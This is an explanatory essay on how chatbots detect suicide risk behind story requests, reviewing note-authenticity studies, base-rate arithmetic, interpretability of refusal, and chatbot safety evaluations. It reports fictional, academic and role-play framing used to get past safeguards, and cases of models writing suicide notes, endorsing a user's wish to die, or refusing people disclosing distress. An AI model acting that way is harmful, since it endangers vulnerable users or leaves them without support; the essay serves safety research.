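Pestian, Nasrallah and colleagues (2010), in *Suicide Note Classification Using Natural Language Processing*, asked 11 mental health professionals and 31 trainee psychiatrists to judge which of these 66 notes were genuine. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. According to the paper's summary, the professionals were right 63% of the time, the trainees 49%, and the best of several machine-learning algorithms 78%. The paper's detailed results are 61%, 51% and 74%, with the same ranking.

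The algorithms relied heavily on the structure of the notes, such as sentence length, word frequency and reading difficulty. Pestian and colleagues think the human judges paid more attention to emotional content. The researchers admit that 66 notes is a small sample. They also trained and tested the algorithms on repeated samples from the same 66, with a statistical correction for the overlap, so the results give little indication of how the algorithms would do on notes from other people.

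Bennell, Jones and Taylor (2011), in *Determining the Authenticity of Suicide Notes*, ran a cleaner test on the same collection. They built a simple statistical rule from 46 of the notes and tried it on the remaining 20, half of them genuine. They measured accuracy as the chance that the rule or a human judge would rate a randomly chosen genuine note as more likely to be genuine than a randomly chosen simulated one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The rule scored 0.73. In the first experiment, with 50 students, untrained students scored 0.49, and those who had learned what to look for also did no better than chance.

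In a second experiment, with 97 students, telling students to ignore everything except the two useful cues raised the score to 0.57, and adding worked examples and feedback raised it to 0.64. Giving them exact cut-off points as well lowered it to 0.55. Police officers do not seem to be especially good at this either. Bennell and colleagues describe an earlier study in which officers judged 30 notes and performed at chance.

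The successful rule is almost comically simple. It uses the average number of words per sentence, *L*, and the number of positive expressions, *P*, such as affection or gratitude:

score = 0.57 − 0.10 × *L* + 0.29 × *P*

A higher score means that the note is more likely to be genuine, because the real notes had shorter sentences and more warmth. Suppose a good novelist writes a note for Daniel, a fictional character, that averages seven words per sentence and expresses love for his sister five times. It scores 1.32, which the rule converts into a 79% chance of being genuine. The rule works on volunteers who imagine a suicide note badly, but a skilled writer or a language model may know that people say loving and practical things in such notes.

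In *Genuine and Simulated Suicide Notes*, Ioannou and Debowska coded the content of the same 33 pairs and found that both kinds of note shared a core of love, apology and kind words about a partner. Most people evidently have some idea of what a suicide note usually contains, though the genuine notes had clearer and more consistent themes.

There are two other reasons not to apply these accuracy figures to chatbots. A user may type a one-sentence request and have the chatbot write the note, so the note's sentence length reflects how the chatbot usually writes. The old notes also came from a narrow group, which Pestian and colleagues describe as white, Protestant American men aged 25 to 59.

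The biggest difference is who wrote the simulated notes. As a humane precaution, Shneidman turned away volunteers he suspected of morbid thoughts by asking them to write about the happiest day of their lives and discarding the result. The collection therefore includes nobody who was writing fiction out of their own suicidal thoughts, whose chapter would be both invented and real. An algorithm trained on these notes had no examples of this case, which matters most here.

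Later work has used more powerful language models without solving this problem. *Automatic identification of suicide notes with a transformer-based deep learning model* sorts text into suicide notes, the last statements of prisoners and ordinary posts, not into genuine and invented notes. To get enough examples, the researchers added online posts whose writers may not have died. They merged the two sets after finding them similar on most of the linguistic features they measured.

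Comparing a person's writing with their own earlier writing may be more promising. *Potential use of text classification tools as signatures of suicidal behavior* (de Ávila Berni, Rabelo-da-Ponte and colleagues, 2018) compared 46 texts from the two months before Virginia Woolf's suicide with 54 from other periods of her life, using her letters and diaries but not her novels. A study of one writer cannot establish a general method, and a chatbot has no earlier writing to compare when it receives a person's first message.

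### A hundred thousand story requests

The note studies also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because half of their notes were genuine. Among people who ask a chatbot for a story about suicide, the share at risk is unknown and probably far below half. This share, the base rate, strongly affects how often a classifier's warnings are right.

The table shows a hypothetical case with 100,000 story requests, each from a different person, and a classifier that catches 80% of the people at risk while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. All of these numbers are illustrative, including the two base rates. The higher rate, 5%, matches the survey figure for suicidal thoughts in the past year, and the lower, 0.15%, is OpenAI's estimate for weekly ChatGPT users. Neither describes people who ask for stories, and the true share could be higher than both.

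| | If 5% are at risk | If 0.15% are at risk |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 5,000 | 150 |
| Correct flags | 4,000 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 9,500 | 9,985 |
| All flags | 13,500 | 10,105 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 30% | 1.2% |
| People at risk whom it misses | 1,000 | 30 |

The positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct, falls from 30% to 1.2% even though the classifier is equally good in both columns. The number of wrong flags hardly changes because nearly everyone in both columns is not at risk, while the number of correct flags falls with the number of people at risk. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

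A company could get rid of wrong flags by setting a higher threshold for flagging, but the classifier would then miss more people at risk. Someone who isn't flagged may still be at risk. The 1,000 people at risk in the first column are treated like any other novelist, so the chatbot's ordinary answer has to be safe.

Predicting deaths is even harder. In the studies McHugh and colleagues pooled, 1.7% of people who expressed suicidal ideation died by suicide during follow-up, and outside psychiatric settings the figure was 0.3%. Most people who say they are suicidal will survive, but they still need help.

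### Evidence from outside the story

Further evidence can raise these low figures considerably. A 5% chance of being at risk means odds of 1 to 19. Suppose the chatbot detects a cue that is ten times as common among people at risk as among everyone else. The odds become 10 to 19, a chance of about 34%. A second cue of the same strength would raise it to 84% if the two were independent. They often won't be, since the same bad week can lead a user to write about both not sleeping and feeling hopeless.

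A cue that is ten times as common among people at risk as among others is strong evidence. The classifier's flag is slightly weaker evidence because it is eight times as common among people at risk (80% against 10%), which raises a 5% chance that someone is at risk to about 30%. If only 0.15% of people are at risk, even the tenfold cue raises the chance to only about 1.5%.

Very little in the story itself is likely to be evidence that strong. The chapter needs Daniel's despair, so it will be there whether a novelist or a person in danger made the request. Among people who ask for a story about suicide, those at risk might get a bleak scene somewhat more often, but not ten times as often. This is a judgement, because none of the studies above measured such ratios for chatbot fiction. It fits the research on notes, where readers who had only the text often did no better than chance.

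What the user says outside the story can be far more informative than the story itself. Few contented novelists would mention, between drafts, that they have been thinking about dying themselves. Context can also change how details in the chapter read. If the user said last week that they had thirty essays to mark and that only their sister still called, Daniel's job and his spare key look less like invention. This isn't proof, because novelists constantly borrow from their own lives, but the chapter alone would give no reason to suspect that Daniel is based on the user.

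A chatbot can also briefly ask how the user is finding the subject. The question would seem ordinary from an editor, and it gives a person writing about themselves an opening to say so. The evidence on denial suggests that the chatbot should treat such a disclosure as important but a denial as only mildly reassuring.

How the chatbot responds to a flag should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If 30% of flags are correct, there are a little over two wrong flags for every correct one. If 1.2% are correct, there are about 83. A kind question or a helpline number does little enough harm to be worthwhile even at those rates. Refusing the chapter, suspending the account or alerting someone's family requires much better evidence. With a base rate of 0.15%, a company that called a relative after every flag would alarm about 83 families over a piece of fiction for each one it had reason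 to call.

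## Why a fictional frame changes a model's answer

Better evidence about a user helps only if it changes the model's reply. Suppose someone mentions between drafts of a story that they can't see the point of going on, then asks for a scene in which a character describes exactly how he plans to die. If the model supplies the details, it may have failed to detect the risk, or it may have detected the risk and supplied them anyway, and the reply could be identical in both cases.

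Here, a model has "noticed" a risk if researchers can find a trace of it, either in the model's internal numbers or in the reasoning that many newer models write out before they reply. The word doesn't imply awareness. There are several explanations of why fiction might lead to either failure, but researchers have tested most of them on other dangerous subjects, not on self-harm.

### Competing aims in training

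Developers train a model to do what users ask and to hold back when an answer could hurt someone. These aims usually agree, but attempts to get round safeguards exploit the cases where they conflict. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) credits this idea to 2023 work by Wei and colleagues.

How a model balances the two aims on a new request depends on which training examples the request resembles, because training adjusts the model's parameters until its answers to those examples score well. It doesn't install a rule that ranks one aim above the other. A request for Daniel's scene resembles ordinary story requests, where a vivid scene scored well, more than it resembles blunt questions about methods, where a refusal scored well. Developers also train some models to play characters, and a model that interrupts a scene to give a helpline number breaks character.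 Safe-completion training eases this conflict by rewarding a good scene that leaves out the dangerous details.

Training on people's ratings can add to this effect. Saltz and Leibowicz note that it favours agreeable answers, which can mean validating thoughts that a suicidal person needs someone to question.

Some evidence suggests that a story can outweigh other instructions. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), which did not study self-harm, reports that the narrative around an interactive task changed how models behaved and could override the persona they had been told to adopt.

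In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17, on topics that included suicide and self-harm. They also read the reasoning that some of the models wrote before replying. Sometimes the reasoning mentioned a risk but put off a protective step, such as suggesting a helpline. This was almost always because the teenager had already turned that step down. The simulated teenagers were not asking for fiction, but a novelist's instructions, like the teenagers' refusals, express what the user wants, usually in far more detail.

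This explanation fits every result, because we can attribute a refusal to write Daniel's scene to caution and a completed scene to helpfulness. To test the explanation, researchers have to measure something before the model answers.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

As a model processes a request, it represents each word or fragment as a long list of numbers, which it revises at every layer of the network. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

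*d* = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

Researchers call the result a direction, *d*. A new request's score is how far it lies along *d*. Adding *d* to the model's numbers, or removing it, shows whether the score affects the answer or is only correlated with it.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. Earlier work had found a direction in models' internal activations that controls refusal, and many researchers had assumed that it also represented harm. The paper examined activations at the last word of the user's request and at the end of the formatting markers that follow it and hand over to the assistant. Requests grouped by harmfulness at the last word, even when the model went on to answer them, and by whether the model would refuse at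 the end of the markers.

Zhao and colleagues then gave models harmless requests and asked whether each one could cause harm. When they pushed the models' internal numbers along the harmfulness direction, the answer changed from no to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, although the same push makes a model refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply, or refuse one it represents as harmless. Some methods of getting round safeguards weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place.

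Refusal may be a superficial behaviour. A reader of the authors' online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that "refusal" in the second experiment meant answering no rather than declining to answer. The authors replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by prompting the words models use to refuse. That would help explain why refusals depend so much on how a request looks. The authors also found that the harmfulness direction varied between kinds of risk, so a result about weapons or fraud may not carry over to suicide.

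In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm. They then gave models real social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. People who write such posts are typically expressing distress, not asking for instructions, yet some models refused to engage with the posts. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two small models that refused most often, the general direction predicted these refusals well, ranking a refused post above an answered one 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the set of posts.

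The direction also helped cause the refusals. In samples that the researchers filled with posts the model tended to refuse, removing the direction cut Llama's refusal rate from between 30% and 39% to under 1%. Removing a random direction made little difference.

A plea for help can set off the same mechanism as a request for something dangerous. Goel and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the model interprets the two in the same way. But it fits the idea that refusal responds to surface features, since words about suicide seem to be enough to trigger it even when the user hasn't asked for anything harmful. A story could make refusal less likely, because a harmful request inside it looks less like the direct requests that models learned to refuse. This last point is an inference, because the researchers did not test stories.

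### Role-play and the assistant character

In role-play, the model also has to speak as somebody else. Its developer trains it to answer as one character, the helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how firmly three openly available models stay in that character.

Researchers had each model answer the same 240 questions while playing 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its internal numbers for each role. The roles differed most in how fantastical or how professional and assistant-like they were, and the models' ordinary manner was close to the professional end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average for the ordinary assistant minus the average for the roles. Moving a model's numbers towards the assistant made it less likely to give harmful answers when told to play a harmful character.

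Next, the researchers had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed in the assistant's usual range during coding and writing help but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Emotional disclosures and requests to write in a particular voice caused drift, while editing and practical questions kept the models close to their usual range. Asking for a tighter second paragraph in Daniel's chapter should therefore cause less drift than asking the model to speak as Daniel. A person in danger who writes through Daniel might cause drift in both ways, by disclosing feelings and by asking for his voice.

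Drift from the assistant isn't harmful in itself. A model playing an angel was about as far from the assistant as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52).

Two of the simulated conversations involved possible suicidal thoughts but no fictional frame. In one, Llama 3.3 70B gradually began to claim a special bond with a distressed user and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. In the other, Qwen 3 32B offered itself as the user's only companion and missed a possible allusion to suicide.

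Lu and colleagues then limited the drift with a method they call activation capping:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the model's list of numbers at one layer, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along the axis, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 10, the formula moves a model that has drifted to 6 back to 10 and leaves a model at 12 unchanged. The researchers set *τ* at roughly the assistant's typical position and applied the rule across several layers.

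The limit reduced harmful answers to role-based attempts to get round safeguards by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the two conversations with the same user messages, both models suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised serious distress. The researchers don't claim that these replies were ideal, and two replayed conversations can't show how often the method would work. The users were simulated, and the models were not the most advanced of their time. None of the four tests measured fiction, so it is unknown whether the method would cause problems for novelists, for example by keeping a model so close to its assistant persona that it makes Daniel sound like a consultant.

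Other studies suggest that role-play interferes with the step between recognizing that a request is harmful and refusing it. Chowdhury and colleagues found that models in role-play still distinguished harmful from harmless requests while processing them, but the distinction was weaker at the point where the answer begins. Reversing some of the internal changes restored refusals. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by manipulating two small models directly. A compliant persona kept the models from expressing a refusal they had already computed. In one of the models, though, more than half of the resulting answers were incoherent or only partly complied.

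The compliant persona was almost unrelated to Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis, so a model could stay near the assistant on that axis and still be too obliging. Fiction and role-play may also need different fixes. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that strengthening refusal was enough to stop most attempts that used a fictional frame, while role-play also required weakening the persona. These three studies used general sets of harmful requests and did not look specifically at self-harm.

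### Long conversations

A novelist may exchange hundreds of messages with a chatbot over one book. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It gave the example of a model that correctly suggests a hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its rules.

One possible reason is consistency. Anthropic explains that a model treats the earlier replies in a conversation as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so one poor answer makes another more likely. The company tested this by having newer models continue real conversations about mental health, suicide and self-harm, some of which older models had handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for its predecessor, Opus 4.1, so developers can evidently reduce the problem.

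Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured how the safety of models' replies declined under persistent pressure in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three open models on medical advice and weapons, with a second copy of each model playing a user who kept pursuing the same harmful aim. An automated classifier judged 85% to 100% of first replies safe, 38% to 61% of sixth replies, and 15% to 44% of 51st replies. Later in the conversations, the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe while the replies kept getting worse. This is consistent with the models building on their own earlier concessions. However, a mild follow-up question can still pursue a harmful aim, and the researchers did not check the classifier's ratings against human judgements.

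Lu and colleagues found, however, that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. Drift from the assistant character is therefore unlikely to account for all of the weakening over time.

A longer conversation can make a model more likely to acknowledge suicide risk. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the odds that the model did so rose by 62% roughly every two turns as users disclosed more. Someone who keeps talking openly about suicidal thoughts gives the model more evidence of the risk.

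People often reveal distress in fragments, however. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with mental health support workers to write five cues for each of nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They placed the cues in a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, either all together in the last message or spread throughout. Four of the six models (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) responded as the support workers wanted 26% to 59% of the time when the cues came together, but only 3% to 6% of the time when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better, at 68% to 97% and 59% to 87% respectively.

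Both versions were equally long, so length alone can't explain the gap. The models responded to cues that appeared together but mostly failed to combine scattered ones. Peart and colleagues also describe a study of suicide risk by Liu and colleagues. Assistants in that study intervened appropriately 87.5% of the time when they received a user's messages as a single prompt, but 50% of the time when the same messages formed a five-turn conversation. Neither study used fiction, but a person writing about themselves might well scatter cues in the same way, mentioning after one draft that they aren't sleeping and saying something about their sister after another.

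OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that training ChatGPT to connect earlier warning signs with later requests had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not give the starting rate. If the share of safe responses rose by half, it started at two thirds or less, so this test must have been much harder than the earlier one.

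### Telling the two failures apart

A model's written reasoning can suggest whether it missed a risk or noticed the risk and failed to act. Mock and colleagues had an AI model compare the reasoning of nine chatbots with their replies, across all the topics in the study. When the reasoning did not identify a risk, 66% of replies failed the clinicians' criteria. The failure rate was 58% when the reasoning identified the risk but did not include a plan for every step the criteria called for, and 14% when it identified the risk and included a plan for every step.

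Some of that difference may exist because easier cases are easier both to recognise and to plan for. Written reasoning can also leave out part of what influenced an answer. Still, the chatbots failed to connect a detail with a risk far more often than they overlooked it completely. In the reasoning before their first reply, they failed to mention only 1% of the details that clinicians had marked as important, but they mentioned another 30% without treating them as a safety concern.

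Fiction probably makes that connection harder. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of four small models to separate self-harm posts from other posts. Most of the self-harm posts the classifiers missed used figurative language, referred to popular culture, or had a legal or news setting. The posts they wrongly flagged included descriptions of other people's crises. A chapter about Daniel describes somebody else and is likely to contain metaphors, so it could cause both kinds of error, though larger models may do better.

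Another way to separate the failures is to tell the model about the risk and see whether its reply improves. If it does, the model had failed to detect the risk. Goel and colleagues tested this with eight models by adding labels to the posts they gave them. On posts from a Reddit community for people with suicidal thoughts, the labels named themes such as loneliness and feeling like a burden. Refusals fell in the models that had refused most, but no model's answers became significantly safer by the researchers' criteria, and four models' answers became worse. The share of GPT-4o-mini's answers with at least one fault rose from 39% to 57%.

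The researchers also tested a protocol, written with clinicians, that told the models to acknowledge what the person had disclosed, ask about immediate safety and help them find support. Without any labels, it significantly reduced faults in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Telling the models how to respond worked much better than labeling what they were dealing with, though the exact percentages deserve some caution because an AI model did the scoring.

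Neither experiment included a fictional frame. In Schoene and Canca's self-harm tests, the chatbots that answered under an academic frame had first responded protectively, so they had detected the risk at least once. The tests can't show whether the chatbots still detected it at all when the harmful answer began. Researchers could find out by giving a model the same self-harm request with and without a story around it and measuring the harmfulness and refusal signals that Zhao and colleagues identified. A weaker harmfulness signal would mean the story kept the model from detecting the risk, while a drop in the refusal signal alone would mean the model detected the risk and helped anyway.

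A model that fails to notice signs of risk needs to get better at connecting them, especially when they are indirect or spread over many messages. General safety instructions may not be enough. When Mock and colleagues told chatbots that the user was a teenager and gave the chatbots safety rules, the overall failure rate fell from 43% to 25%, but the rate of failure to respond to indirect suicide risk stayed at 52%.

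If a model detects the risk and helps anyway, developers can train it to connect harm with refusal more strongly. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that does this, making a model more likely to refuse when it detects harm. This could work well for the method information in Daniel's scene, but refusal would be a poor response to the user's remark about not seeing the point of going on. Some models already refuse people who disclose suicidal thoughts, but when Goel and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama, the share of faulty answers to the Reddit posts rose from 48% to 72%. Such a user needs the model to withhold the method and still reply to the remark, which is closer to the clinicians' protocol.

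## What tests of chatbots have found

In 2025, Schoene and Canca found that several of six chatbots gave harmful information about suicide or self-harm after they recast the request as academic. Their larger follow-up study, which Northeastern University described in August 2026, covered eight chatbots and 16 conditions, including eating disorders, substance use, bipolar disorder and postpartum depression as well as suicide and self-harm. This time, most of the chatbots resisted repeated attempts to bypass their safeguards on suicide and self-harm. On nearly all the other conditions, the researchers got highly detailed information with very little effort.

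Safeguards were consistently more likely to fail when the researchers' messages hid a harmful intention than when they stated it openly. In one conversation, the researchers posed as a novelist whose character wanted to conceal her postpartum depression from her family or doctor. DeepSeek suggested something the character could tell them, then described what she was really going through. The reply is quite good as fiction, but a real mother could use the suggestion immediately. Asked about an underage girl and drugs, one model wrote what Schoene called "a whole novel", which included practical ideas.

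So posing as a novelist can still get around safeguards on subjects that companies have paid less attention to. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have clear policies on suicide and self-harm but have not explicitly extended them to many of the other conditions. Companies seem to have trained their chatbots to be careful about suicide without making them careful about fictional framing in general. If so, a request about suicide that doesn't resemble the ones in training could still get through.

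The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all had failure rates of 81% across the conditions, possibly because each failed on exactly 13 of the 16. Claude did best overall, and Grok matched Claude Sonnet. The researchers held hundreds of conversations across 128 combinations of eight chatbots and 16 conditions, so each combination probably had fewer than eight conversations. The study is good evidence that failures were easy to produce, but much weaker evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

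### Fifty thousand simulated conversations

Transluce published a far larger evaluation on 31 August 2026, with more than 50,000 simulated conversations between chatbots and people experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. It tested 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek.

Software played the users from 157 invented profiles, many of which Transluce designed as difficult edge cases. If Transluce spread the conversations evenly, each variant had about 650, or roughly four with each simulated user. The conversations contained over a million messages in total, about 20 each. Unlike in real use, every model can have the same 157 users, so a difference between two models can't come from one having easier users.

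Transluce adjusted its simulated users to talk more like real chatbot users, with help from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios, the two companies scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce has also released a dataset describing how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude.

This is an advance on the prompts that researchers had mostly been making up themselves. But Transluce had to rely on the companies' scans of their own users. Like OpenAI's estimate of users at risk, these scans may miss a person who speaks only through a character, so their value for studying fictional framing is less certain. To let readers judge its independence, Transluce published a template of the legal agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

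Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half have a well understood effect on people in crisis. The other half are more exploratory, and Transluce identified them during the evaluation. Willingness to write fiction that may be about the user's own suicide seems to be one of these, since Transluce calls it a grey area it identified during the work.

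### What became rare and what persisted

In tests by Transluce, recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support much more often than earlier models had. In tests involving delusions and mania, the newest models reinforced the user's beliefs or state in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

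"Almost no cases" is reassuring, but even 50,000 conversations can't rule out a rare failure. Suppose one variant never endorsed suicide in its 650 conversations. A common rule of thumb estimates the highest plausible true rate by dividing 3 by the number of trials, which here gives about 0.5%, or around 5,000 out of a million people a week. The real rate could well be lower, because Transluce chose many of its simulated users for their difficulty. It could also be higher, because 650 conversations with only 157 users provide less information than 650 with different users.

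Transluce observed that many of the remaining failures arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still produce creative writing even when details suggest that it may be about the user's own suicide. A few also still help users prepare for death, for instance by writing farewell notes to loved ones.

Axios grouped creative writing with farewell notes and reported that most models were too willing to help with both. Transluce itself was more careful, describing practical help with preparing for death as occurring in "few remaining instances", so help with farewell notes is probably much rarer than help with fiction. The difference matters because a note someone intends to leave is more directly dangerous than most stories.

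Axios also reported that chatbots increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in the same response. A chatbot might tell the user to seek support and then write Daniel's farewell note in full. This is a partial improvement, since older models were more likely to supply harmful material without expressing concern. But an evaluation that only checks for a helpline number would pass many of the replies that worried Transluce.

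Whether such a reply is a failure depends on what the chatbot supplies. Adding a helpline number does not make method information safe, and it does little to make a finished farewell note safe if the user has said they plan to die. But when a novelist with no sign of distress asks for a sad chapter, a short expression of concern followed by the chapter may be the right reply. A bleak story for someone who does seem distressed is harder to judge. Transluce has shown that models will write one, but nobody has yet shown whether writing it with a chatbot raises or lowers the risk that such a person will harm themselves.

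Other evaluations have found a similar gap in how chatbots handle obvious and less obvious risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by the company Mpathic, for which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role-played conversations of 10 to 15 turns. The six models tested generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness. Mpathic's separate test on eating disorders included cues that the user presented as dieting, discipline or fitness, which resemble a pretext except that the user may believe them.

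In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported for *Time* on research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer the user to resources.

### Apps and developer interfaces

Most outside evaluators test models through an API, a developer interface for sending messages straight to a model. Most people use an app, where the company can add a system prompt, classifiers and banners. If the app is much safer, API tests exaggerate the danger to ordinary users.

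Transluce obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare the two. It found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from the banners that point to crisis resources. A person who asks an app for a story about their own suicide may therefore get much the same story as a tester would, with a helpline number beside it.

Companies no longer offer the older models in their apps, so Transluce could test GPT-4o only through the API. Transluce acknowledges that the model may have behaved differently when it was available in ChatGPT. Part of the apparent improvement since then could come from testing the old model without its app's safeguards. That seems unlikely to explain most of the improvement, because the apps made little difference for the models Transluce could test both in the app and through the API.

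Anthropic has reported a larger benefit from its app's instructions. In June 2026, it found that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and wrote that updates to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with this. In July, it found that the app's safety instructions improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations. It also reported an improvement on Claude.ai for Claude Mythos 5.1.

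Both findings can be true. Transluce described a general pattern across several companies and many behaviours, while Anthropic tested its own instructions, partly on requests that had nothing to do with mental health. A company can also write a system prompt to fix a particular weakness it has just found. But the fix applies only to that app, and another firm that builds a writing tool on the same model may not know about the weakness.

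### Anthropic's scores by type of test

Anthropic's post from December 2025 shows how much a result can depend on the type of test. The single messages in its evaluation had no earlier conversation behind them. For the multi-turn test, the company checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions, offered resources without being overbearing, and avoided both refusing too much and sharing too much. The last test used the resumed real conversations described earlier. Anthropic published these results for three of its models:

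| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk: appropriate reply | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Single benign message: refusal | 0% | 0.075% | 0.075% |
| Multi-turn conversation: appropriate reply | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Resumed real conversation: appropriate reply | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The older Opus 4.1 looks almost as safe as Opus 4.5 on single messages, where the gap between them is 1.4 percentage points. The gap grows to 30 points in multi-turn conversations and 55 in resumed ones. The larger gaps matter for novelists because their conversations are nearly always multi-turn.

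The refusal rates are also less informative about fiction than they seem, because the benign messages were on topics such as suicide prevention research, and Daniel's chapter would fall in the ambiguous group, for which Anthropic gives no score.

Later publications describe newer models but don't settle this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's testing before release. According to its summary, the model rarely refused benign requests and performed comparably to Claude Opus 5 on mental health, which the summary treats as a single category. Anthropic had found that Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but that its replies were sometimes too long and detailed when the aim was to reduce harm. Fiction could make that tendency harder to notice, because length and detail are usually desirable in a chapter.

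Scores from successive models may not show a reliable trend, because the grading can change between tests. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64%, well below its predecessor's 86%, and Claude Mythos Preview then scored 94%. Anthropic updated its graders over this period to check for crisis referral, among other things, so the apparent fall may come from stricter marking. Scores from the same test on the same date are much safer to compare.

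### Teenage users and companion chatbots

Researchers have also tested chatbots while posing as teenagers. *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, a 2025 Associated Press report carried by PBS, describes one such test of ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote suicide notes and poems about self-harm for the researchers. Nearly half the time, it volunteered further information, including ways to reach a bigger audience with a post that glorified self-harm.

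A chatbot's replies are partly random, as the report points out, and the researchers sometimes let ChatGPT steer the conversation. This affects how to read any claim that testers "were able to get" a harmful answer. If a chatbot fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a chatbot fails one time in ten, a tester who tries once has a 10% chance of seeing a failure, and one who tries ten times has a 65% chance, so the two can accurately report different results. A failure found in ten tries is useful to know about, because a distressed person may also try ten times, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot fails.

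Brewster and colleagues used simulated teenagers with health crises to compare general chatbots with companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and JanitorAI, which speak as a particular person or character. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes the study, which was published in October 2025. General chatbots failed to refer the teenager to appropriate resources in about 25% of conversations. Companion chatbots did worse on all five measures: appropriateness, empathy, understandability, referral to resources and recognising when a human professional should take over.

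With a companion chatbot, the user is in role-play from the first message. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that staying in character weakens safeguards, but it can't establish that, because companion services may also run on different models and invest less in safety. A fairer test would give one model the same teenager's messages twice, once answering as itself and once as a character. Brewster also cautions that the study didn't compare the chatbots' advice with that of clinicians, which makes it hard to draw general conclusions about the advice's quality.

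Neither test shows how today's chatbots treat teenagers, because both took place in 2025, before much of the improvement that Transluce measured. However, Transluce's results were for simulated users in crisis, not for teenage accounts in particular.

### How lifelike the simulated users are

Nearly all these results depend on invented users, because they let researchers study dangerous replies without exposing anyone in crisis to them. But an unconvincing user can make a chatbot look better or worse than it is.

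VERA-MH is an open-source evaluation of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. One language model plays the users, and another scores the conversations against a rubric that reflects clinical practice. When the developers asked clinicians to assess the simulated users, the clinicians gave mixed ratings for realism. They also disagreed about how well the conversations conveyed the intended level of suicide risk and the intended way of disclosing it. The clinicians rated an earlier version, and the developers have continued to revise it. If a clinician can't see the intended risk in a simulated user, it is unclear whether a chatbot that misses it has made a mistake.

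Simulating depressed users is difficult, partly because developers train language models to be safe, which limits how well the models can imitate the way depressed people speak. Depression also varies greatly between individuals. A simulated user may therefore seem like a textbook case, while the hard cases for a chatbot are people who joke, change the subject and mention the important thing only once.

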